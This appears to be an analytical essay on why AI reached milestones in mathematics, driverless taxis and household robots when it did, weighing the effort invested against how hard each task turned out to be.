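1. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into tens of millions of Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a mathematical statement that the system can practise proving or disproving.
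2. A neural network learned from code and mathematical text, and then from Lean proofs that people had written.
3. The network guided a search. At each point it suggested possible next steps and estimated how promising each position was, while Lean rejected any step that broke the rules.
4. Whenever the search found a proof or a disproof, reinforcement learning strengthened the choices that led to it. The improved network could then solve harder problems, which gave it more to learn from.
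5. For a hard contest problem, the system generated a great many variants, such as special cases and simplified versions, and went through the same training on those while it attempted the original.

In the last stage, Google DeepMind ran a full course of training for a single problem, an extreme case of focused effort.

At the 2024 IMO, people translated the six problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including problem 6, which only five contestants solved. An improved AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved either problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold, although some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

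### The general models of 2025

OpenAI's gold-medal project started only a few months before the July 2025 contest and had a core team of three. Scientific American interviewed two of them, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, for *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). The team's experimental model worked within the students' time limits, without internet access or mathematical software, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists graded them. The model solved five problems for 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold, and left the sixth unanswered. Of the 630 contestants, 26 scored higher.

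Google DeepMind's entry, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, also scored 35 while working in ordinary language within the time limit, and the IMO's own markers graded its proofs. A year earlier, the company had needed days of computation on problems that people had translated by hand, whereas this general model read the original text.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it about twice Christiano's probability. The result therefore favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of two, which is fairly modest evidence. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which didn't happen, at least not in these results. His rule normally counted problem 6 as the hardest, but switched to problem 3 if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. That was the case in 2024, so AlphaProof's most impressive solution, to problem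 6, didn't count. In 2025 problem 6 did count, and both companies' models failed to solve it.

Both companies described their models as general-purpose, but they disclosed different details of their training. Google DeepMind said it had used new reinforcement learning methods with data on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. It had also given the model a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on approaching IMO problems. This was clearly focused effort on mathematics, even if the underlying model had many other uses.

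OpenAI disclosed less. Wei told Scientific American that the team wanted methods that would work outside mathematics, and Hsu credited some surprising gains to letting the model think for hours instead of minutes. She also said the project had required a way to grade outputs that aren't single answers. That would provide the missing way to grade proofs in ordinary language, but she didn't explain how it worked. Wei belonged to OpenAI's MathGen team and personally graded answers to an internal test set. OpenAI hasn't said how much mathematics the model trained on or how it would have performed with less.

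As with o3 in programming, developers may still have trained a general-purpose model heavily in the domain, but the 2025 results show that they no longer needed a separate system built around a formal checker. The ordinary-language models reached gold first, although a simple reading of verifier's law would have predicted that formal systems would, since Lean checks proofs quickly and almost without error. This was probably because the ordinary-language models could be trained on much more existing mathematics and because the companies found a good enough substitute for a perfect check.

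### Why companies worked on it

Nobody pays much for olympiad proofs, so direct revenue can't explain the effort. Prestige was part of the motivation. Hsu and Wei had both competed in mathematics as students, and Hsu said the IMO's fame among AI researchers made it an inspiring target. The contest is also a convenient test, with new problems every year, a fixed time limit and human scores for comparison. Wei called mathematics a good proving ground because people can agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than on whether a poem is good.

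The OpenAI researchers also hoped their work would carry over to other tasks. Wei compared problems by how long they take a strong human: a second or two for a school exercise, about ten minutes for a question on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and 90 minutes for an IMO problem. A model that could reason coherently for 90 minutes might be useful for other long tasks. Hsu said that everything in the project had to help build artificial general intelligence and better models for users, and that OpenAI was already applying the methods outside mathematics.

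The incentive was therefore partly commercial, though indirect. Housework and office work are worth far more than olympiad solutions, but the olympiad offered a quick, public measure of progress towards a system that might do many kinds of work. This complicates the claim that companies work on whatever is economically valuable, because a domain can attract effort by being easy to measure even when almost nobody will pay for the result.

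### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Research mathematics is a harder test of the same abilities, because there is no answer key and nobody knows in advance whether a problem is solvable. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946 that grid-like arrangements were essentially the best possible, and the model found better ones. OpenAI said the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or directed at this problem in particular. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes the model as trained for general reasoning.

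Much bigger results followed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Problems, in September and released hundreds of further results in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude.

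The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line. If this is true, the number of primes below a given size stays about as close to its expected value as possible.

Claude had already made progress on a related question in August. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2 percent. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased research model to make a real attempt at the full hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two developed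 the key ideas, 13 contributed to those ideas, 30 tried to find new ones and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. His later contributions were mostly encouragement.

The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens, which would cost $3,100 at an assumed price of $100 per million, excluding the text the model read. The final search probably cost little compared with training the model, so most of the effort behind the result went into training, which we can't see.

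Anthropic wrote in August that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. The November proof took a different approach. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge started from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. The method constructs polynomials that vanish to a high order at many points, but ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing to a high order. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

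The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and a draft in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed the proof without having to read it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separate programs checked the logic. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

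Unpaid work was important here, as in programming contests. The proof's only direct dependency is Mathlib, which mathematicians had been building for years. Lean also proved useful for checking finished work, even though the general models of 2025 had reached gold without it. However, such a check can't establish that a formal proof matches the written one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists a paper showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. Wrong translations did little harm when AlphaProof was practising, but they matter when a formal proof is meant to confirm a written argument.

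Anthropic has said very little about how it trained the systems behind these results. Its account of the August work covers the prompts, the computation and the division of labour, but not whether the research model had extra training in mathematics. It appears to have published nothing about how it trained the system behind the November proof. Before then, Claude models had generally scored lower on mathematics than their overall level would suggest, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, although the gap may have been narrowing. This is only weak evidence against an unusually heavy focus on mathematics, because it concerns released models.

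Human expertise was also part of the effort. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the knowledge of the person guiding it. According to Torres's summary of another Quanta report, Alpöge and Claude worked for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The proof therefore does not measure what Claude could do alone, although Alpöge wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end.

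### Effort, or an easier domain than people assumed

Minerva and AlphaGeometry provide the best evidence for the effort explanation, because both can be compared with a general model that lacked the specialised training. Minerva's training raised PaLM's score on MATH from 8.8 to 33.6 percent with one answer per problem, and AlphaGeometry solved ten more problems than its symbolic engine did with GPT-4's help. Nobody has published such a comparison for the 2025 gold medals or the Riemann proof. Although we know that the companies worked on mathematics and that their models became very good at it, we don't know how much of the improvement came from that work.

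The speed also suggests that people had overestimated the difficulty. The MATH forecast looked less than a year ahead, so the forecasters can't have badly misjudged how much money would be available and must have underestimated how far a modest amount of specialised work would go. Similarly, three people took OpenAI's existing models to IMO gold in a few months. Those models had taken enormous effort to build, but companies wanted them for many reasons besides olympiad mathematics.

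A similar error occurred with the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a 10 percent chance that anyone, including AI, would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of the year. Events with a 10 percent chance do happen, so one such surprise doesn't prove the forecasters were careless. But they were forecasting only a short way ahead, so unforeseen spending probably doesn't explain most of their error.

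Mathematics suits language models in ways that are easy to miss when judging difficulty by human experience. The whole problem fits into text, failed attempts use few resources and break nothing, and developers can generate unlimited practice problems. A model can also pursue hundreds of bad ideas without getting tired. The Riemann proof suggests another advantage, since no person could keep its 250,000 pages in mind. Torres notes that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

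Tao had said in March that a proof would probably require a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. Experts don't yet understand the argument well enough to say whether Claude's decisive idea fits either description, or whether the main achievement was to combine a very large amount of known mathematics. If Claude mostly combined known mathematics, the problem was hard for people partly because of limits on memory and time that machines don't share.

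It seems most likely that effort determined when the olympiad milestones arrived, and that the nature of mathematics made the necessary effort much smaller than experts had assumed. The case for effort is less well documented than in programming, but the case for unexpected ease is stronger because forecasters made numerical predictions that were off by years. Williams suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

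## Self-driving cars

Companies have had far stronger commercial reasons to automate driving than to win mathematics medals, and they started much earlier. Google began work on a self-driving car in 2009. By 2022 the industry had put about $100 billion into the technology, according to a McKinsey estimate reported by Bloomberg Businessweek that October. But most of the services that companies had promised for 2017 to 2020 arrived years late or never. Driverless taxis now carry large numbers of passengers in American and Chinese cities.

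### From desert races to taxi services

DARPA, the American defence research agency, started the modern field with a race. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest without a driver. No vehicle finished, and the best got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a similar 132-mile course, and Stanford University's came first. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air force base, where six vehicles finished a course that required them to obey traffic rules among other robots and human drivers.

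Google hired several engineers from those teams. Its project, which became the company Waymo in 2016, first aimed to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without the person behind the wheel taking over. It met that goal in 2010.

A self-driving car's software repeats the same steps many times a second. It combines readings from cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) to work out where the car is and what is around it. It then predicts how other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will move, picks a path, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. Prediction is hard because those road users also react to the car.

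The quick early progress encouraged companies to make confident predictions. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to try the cars within five years. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. General Motors planned to launch a commercial service in dense cities in 2019. Only Brin's prediction came close to coming true. In 2017 Waymo began giving rides to selected families around Phoenix, with an employee at the wheel.

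Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. The service stayed small for years, and Waymo (2023) did not report its first million miles without a human driver until February 2023. It then grew rapidly, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

Other companies gave up. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which they had backed jointly, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Cruise had run driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, when a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of its cars. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended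 the company's driverless permits that month.

### The services in late 2026

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. This was 50 percent more than a year earlier, but weekly rides were only about 8 percent above their previous peak in April, as calculated from state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo had stopped driving on freeways for more than two months between April and September. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the number of cities with Waymo service at 14 in early September. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five of them, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

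Tesla is a long way behind Waymo. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that Tesla's cars had driven a million miles with no supervisor on board by 3 September 2026, up from 380,000 in late July. Waymo had reached that figure more than three years earlier. Tesla's service opened in Fort Worth on 2 November, making it the company's seventh city without safety monitors in the cars, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026).

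In China, Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about the level Waymo had reached that spring. Pony.ai and WeRide also carry paying passengers there without drivers.

These services still need people to help the cars. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff assisted its cars in California 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles. Waymo says the staff give the car extra information in difficult or uncommon situations. One person in an office can do this for many cars in turn, so the service doesn't need a driver in each one.

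### How reliable a driverless car has to be

An AI system can fail one of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still win gold, but driving allows far fewer serious failures. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, or one for every 92 million miles. A car travelling nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take about 420 years to cover that distance.

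Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the RAND Corporation, asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no worse. Suppose each mile carries a probability *F* of a death. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To reach a confidence level *C*, the fleet has to drive far enough that this chance falls to 1 − *C*, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

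With *C* at 95 percent and *F* at the human rate of 0.0000000109, *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes much longer, because the test has to distinguish between two similar rates. Comparing injury rates takes fewer miles than comparing death rates, because injuries are more common.

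| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if it has no deaths or injuries at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Better than human drivers, if its true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figures in the second row give the fleet an 80 percent chance of passing.

Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. At that pace, 275 million miles would have taken more than a thousand years. Waymo now drives roughly 50 million miles a quarter. The June post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives a total of more than 220 million driverless miles through March, and the company's safety data show 271.3 million through June. At that rate, driving 275 million miles takes five and a half quarters. Showing a 20 percent improvement in deaths would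 take Waymo about 55 years, whereas an automatic judge can check a contest program within seconds.

Waymo's total must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but the test requires driving that distance without a death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That death counts regardless of who was at fault. With one death, the more general version of Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 435 million miles, and with two, nearly 580 million. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

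Less severe crashes provide good evidence much sooner. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about three crashes instead of the expected 58. An independent study of about 50 million miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. These results apply to a limited kind of driving. The vehicles stay on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and the company's comparison leaves out freeways and includes no cities with much snow.

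### Why effort bought progress slowly

The mileage test alone can't explain the delay, because Waymo didn't wait to pass it. The company opened its Phoenix service in 2020, more than two years before it reached its first million driverless miles. It had to judge safety from other evidence, such as test drives with a person at the wheel, simulations and minor collisions. But the arithmetic shows how little a developer can learn directly about the failures that matter most.

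Most of the difficulty lies in rare events. Google's test fleet would have met a once-in-a-million-miles hazard about once in its first six years, whereas Waymo's present fleet would meet it about 50 times a quarter. Engineers also can't list all such hazards beforehand. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the Cruise car did so with a person trapped underneath. A company learns about these cases fastest by running a large driverless fleet, but it needs to handle most of them before it can responsibly run one.

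The industry could afford the miles. Driving 275 million miles at 25 miles per hour takes 11 million hours. At $30 an hour, test drivers' wages would come to $330 million, a small part of the industry's $100 billion. Supervised miles are less informative, though, because the driver takes over just before the most interesting failures, and developers then have to work out what the car would have done.

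Developers also keep changing the software. By the time a fleet has driven 275 million miles, many of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use. Waymo pools results from all its releases because each one alone has too few miles for firm conclusions. A programmer can test a change to a contest-solving system on thousands of old problems the same afternoon, while someone who changes how a car behaves around cyclists may have to wait months for enough real encounters to see a difference in injuries.

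Simulation helps with rare events because engineers can repeat them as often as they like. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

Simulated driving tests have a weakness because somebody has to decide how the simulated people behave. If the other driver in the simulation brakes a little sooner than a real one would, a dangerous manoeuvre will look safe. Checking the simulation against reality requires data on rare events. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did not have this problem when it trained on mathematics, because a proof that the Lean proof checker accepts during training is also valid outside it.

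### Demonstration and deployment

Driving counts as an early or late AI milestone depending on whether one means demonstration or deployment. In a demonstration, a car drives a particular route, perhaps after many attempts and with a person ready to take over. In a deployment, a company offers the public driverless rides every day and is responsible for every failure. Google demonstrated self-driving in 2010, but deploying it in one group of suburbs took another ten years.

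| Driving milestone | First reached | Compared with the olympiad gold of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A car finishes DARPA's 132-mile desert course | October 2005 | Almost 20 years earlier |
| A car completes ten chosen road routes of 100 miles | 2010 | About 15 years earlier |
| The public can hail a car with no driver in part of one metropolitan area | October 2020 | Nearly 5 years earlier |
| Waymo gives 250,000 rides a week | April 2025 | 3 months earlier |
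| A car can drive wherever and whenever a competent person could | Not yet | Later |

Driving therefore came well before olympiad mathematics by most of these definitions, and after it only by the strictest. It seems late mainly because companies had promised it sooner and because people find driving easy.

Winning a contest medal is closer to giving a demonstration than to running a taxi service. The system sits the contest once, on problems the organisers choose, and loses a few points for a wrong answer. A fairer comparison with a taxi service would be a system that answers the public's mathematical questions every day and almost never gives a wrong proof. By that standard, the gap between mathematics and driving would be smaller, and mathematics might even reach the milestone later.

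### Other explanations for the delay

Regulation has affected where driverless taxis run. In mid-August 2026, California approved a large expansion of Waymo's territory, including San Diego and Sacramento (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). By 2 September the company was carrying public passengers in San Diego, so its cars had probably been ready before the permit arrived. But regulation doesn't explain the longer delay in launching driverless taxis. Arizona welcomed driverless cars and required little of their makers, yet Waymo didn't open there until 2020.

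Liability is harder to separate from difficulty. A company that runs the cars is liable for their crashes, and Cruise's experience suggests that one badly handled accident can end a business. The public may also want a machine to be much safer than the average human driver. If regulators and customers had tolerated cars ten times as dangerous as human drivers, companies could probably have opened services years earlier with the technology they had. The required failure rate is partly a social choice, but developers have to treat it as a fixed part of the task.

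Expensive hardware seems to have limited the size of fleets more than it delayed the first service. Waymo expanded to 11 cities mainly with modified Jaguars, and ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) reports that about 300 of its cheaper new vehicles, the Ojai, were in service by August 2026. Tesla used cheaper hardware, with cameras but no lidar, and could collect data from a huge number of customers' cars, but it removed its safety monitors years after Waymo did. In August 2026, Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) still described its progress as slow. Cheap sensors and plentiful data were evidently not enough, though Tesla may have made the problem harder by leaving out lidar.

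The most persuasive rival explanation is that the early methods were inadequate. In 2009 engineers wrote much of a car's behaviour as explicit rules. Neural networks became good at recognising objects in images only after 2012, and developers have since used them for more of the prediction and planning. Musk said that a version of Tesla's software released to customers in 2024 replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with networks trained on video. If the earlier methods could never have handled enough rare events, spending ten times as much in 2010 might mainly have produced more rules.

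On this view, driving became an easier task as methods improved, and the $100 billion overstates what it had to cost. Companies spent part of that money on approaches they later dropped, and rival firms paid to solve the same problems without sharing their data. Much of the progress in neural networks came from research unrelated to cars, so driving also benefited from work that the $100 billion doesn't include.

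### What the delay says about difficulty

A decade passed between Google's ten routes and Waymo's first public service, even though the incentive was obvious and several rich companies were paying for the work. A shortage of effort can't plausibly explain that delay. Most of it came from the reliability required and from how slowly rare mistakes show up in real-world driving. The delay is better evidence of difficulty than the companies' missed deadlines, because the people who promised those dates were also raising money or selling cars.

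Effort still decided who succeeded. Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept funding Waymo through years with little revenue, while the owners of Argo AI and Cruise stopped. Effort also eventually sped up the feedback, since a large fleet meets as many situations in a quarter as a small one would in decades. Driving was a hard task, but sustained spending and better methods could solve it, at least in mapped cities with mild weather. Waymo was giving 250,000 rides a week less than three years after 2022, when $100 billion of spending had produced little and an observer could easily have concluded that driving would be beyond AI for a generation.

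## Household robots and Moravec's paradox

People have been predicting household robots for even longer than driverless taxis. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of these forecasts. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst thought the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 South Korea's information minister expected every Korean household to have one by 2020. By late 2026 a few robots could fold laundry in homes they had never entered before, with very little human help, but they were much less reliable at other chores.

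### Results in unfamiliar homes

A robot that has learned to make one bed may fail at the next because it is higher, closer to the wall or covered with a thicker duvet. In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence called generalising across such differences the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. The most informative tests therefore take place in homes where the developer has collected no data.

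Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published a detailed test of this kind in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. 박 (2026) describes the rules and results in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. The robot had to finish the whole chore within a time limit, such as one minute per toy or three minutes per towel, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure had trained the robot on all three chores in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new.

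| Chore | Without pretraining on human behaviour | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 trials (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The 40 percent success rate for toys understates how reliably the robot handles each toy, because one dropped toy fails the whole trial. If the robot handles each of 14 toys independently, a 40 percent chance of success on all of them implies about a 94 percent chance on each. But to clear the floor 99 times in 100, it would have to cut its failure rate from about one toy in 16 to about one in 1,400.

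Sunday, a start-up founded in 2024, has concentrated on laundry. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that its robot, Memo, worked in 20 unfamiliar homes in autumn 2026 with no extra training. It folded laundry 121 times and handled 1,860 garments. People controlled it remotely for 0.2 percent of the working time, and their interventions averaged less than three minutes. If each session lasted an hour, that would be about 15 minutes of human control, spread over at least five interventions. These figures don't show how well the robot folded, but IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) reports a folding success rate above 99 percent in Sunday's earlier tests in unfamiliar homes.

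Robots also do well in commercial laundries, where conditions vary less. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from the French start-up Gobano that folded white towels for 18 hours with a 99.5 percent success rate, at 68 percent of a human worker's pace.

Other home robots depend more on people. The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during harder tasks. According to DeGeurin, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls NEO while it does chores. A remote operator may therefore control most of the tidying NEO does.

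There is less evidence about dishes. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, unloaded a dishwasher, but it had learned from data collected in the place where it would work, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Park (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 Can Now Do Your Chores*, describes videos that Google DeepMind released in August 2026 of its Gemini Robotics 2 model folding laundry and picking up objects. Such videos do not show how many attempts failed. Tony Zhao, Sunday's chief executive, has complained about this, and that every company uses its own robot, rooms and objects.

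Shared benchmarks solve part of that problem, and scores on them can be low. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* lists a score of 20.5 percent for Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 model on the public benchmark MolmoSpaces. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five of Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models in six everyday situations they designed to expose failures. The models almost always behaved well when they read about a situation, but when they controlled a simulated robot in it, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

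### How a household robot learns

Many household robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, explain how Physical Intelligence trained the version it released in April 2026:

1. The developers began with Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned to connect images with text.
2. People controlled robots remotely and did chores with them, while a computer recorded the camera images, the positions of the joints and the commands.
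3. Training adjusted the model to predict the commands that followed each moment in the recordings.
4. The developers added recordings of robots working alone, including failures. They labelled these for speed, for quality from 1 to 5, and for mistakes.
5. They also added videos filmed from a person's point of view, and images and text from the web.

In symbols, the third step makes the average of

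log π(a | o, C)

as large as possible. Here *o* is what the robot has recently sensed, *C* is the instruction with its labels, *a* is the next 50 commands, and π is the probability that the model gives to those commands. On most of the company's robots 50 commands cover one second. The method is close to the pretraining of a language model, with movements in place of words.

The labels let the model learn from bad examples without copying them. When they use the model, the developers ask it for quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues trained laundry models on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent of their recordings, and then on all of them. Adding worse recordings kept improving the models trained with labels, but could make those trained without labels worse.

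Robots can easily get a lot of practice at some parts of the job in simulation. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a low-level controller trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. Figure varied the conditions at random so that the controller would also work on real robots. Simulation is probably less useful for laundry, since a crumpled shirt is much harder to simulate than a robot's legs.

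Practice on real objects is slow because somebody has to reset the room. Before each of Figure's trials, people scattered the toys or rumpled the bed. A computer can reset a programming exercise almost instantly, which is one of Karpathy's conditions for a task that a model can practise.

### The data gap

People wrote the text and code on the internet for their own reasons, so language-model developers found most of their training data ready-made. Very few people had any reason to record the hand movements used in housework, so a robotics company has to pay for nearly every hour of that data.

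Remote control produces data slowly. For one experiment, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of their most experienced operators, all in the top 2 percent, who had averaged 375 hours each. Filming people is much faster. 腾讯科技 reports that Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour, grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, which would take some 2,100 people recording around the clock. At that rate, it adds 3,750 hours, the ten operators' combined total, in less than two hours.

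That is still little compared with the text used to train language models. Index would grow by about 18 million hours a year. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 750 million hours to read. Figure would need about 40 years to collect that many hours of film. The comparison is loose, because an hour of film contains far more raw data than an hour of reading, though much of that data is repetitive.

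Film also leaves out much of what a robot needs, such as how hard the fingers press when a hand closes on a glass, and it shows human hands, which differ from a robot's. Sunday tries to narrow this gap with a sensor glove that costs about $200 to make and closely matches the shape of Memo's hand. Volunteers wear it while doing housework, and the robots then practise by themselves on Sunday's test platform.

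The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. Ai and colleagues trained one model without the most varied 20 percent of their robot data and another without a random 20 percent. The first did much worse on short tasks that were in neither model's training data. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, to help build a large and diverse dataset.

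### How much money robotics had

Robotics as a whole was well funded. According to Salvador, factories worldwide had five million industrial robots in 2025 and were installing more than 600,000 a year. But factories can arrange the work around the machine, so their robots can repeat fixed movements, which produce hardly any data about cluttered bedrooms.

Large investment in general-purpose robots is recent. Sunday raised $165 million in early 2026. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success*, writes that Figure decided to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, and 腾讯科技 adds that the company has committed $3.5 billion of computing power to training. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reported that Physical Intelligence, which had no revenue, was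 in talks in October to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. These are large sums for companies without much to sell, but they are still much less than the $100 billion that had gone into self-driving by 2022.

Household robots improved soon after investment in them grew, which gives some support to the idea that they had received too little effort. However, the investment came after researchers had developed the methods. Physical Intelligence built its robot model on a general model of images and text that Google had developed for other purposes. A billion dollars' worth of chore videos would probably have achieved little in 2010, when nobody knew how to train a robot on them. Housework was valuable throughout, so investors most likely stayed away because they expected robots to fail.

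### Moravec's claim and Erdil's version

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. Our ancestors sensed and moved for a billion years, and natural selection made us so good at both that they feel effortless. Abstract thought, which Moravec called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He believed that it seems difficult mainly because people have not yet mastered it.

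Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes the argument more exact. He assumes that the performance of any learning system depends on computing power, data and algorithms. By his estimate, the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so the brain's whole education takes

10⁹ × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶) = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

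Leading AI systems already use at least as much compute as the human brain, and far more data. Erdil concludes that if people are still better at something, the brain must have a better algorithm for it.

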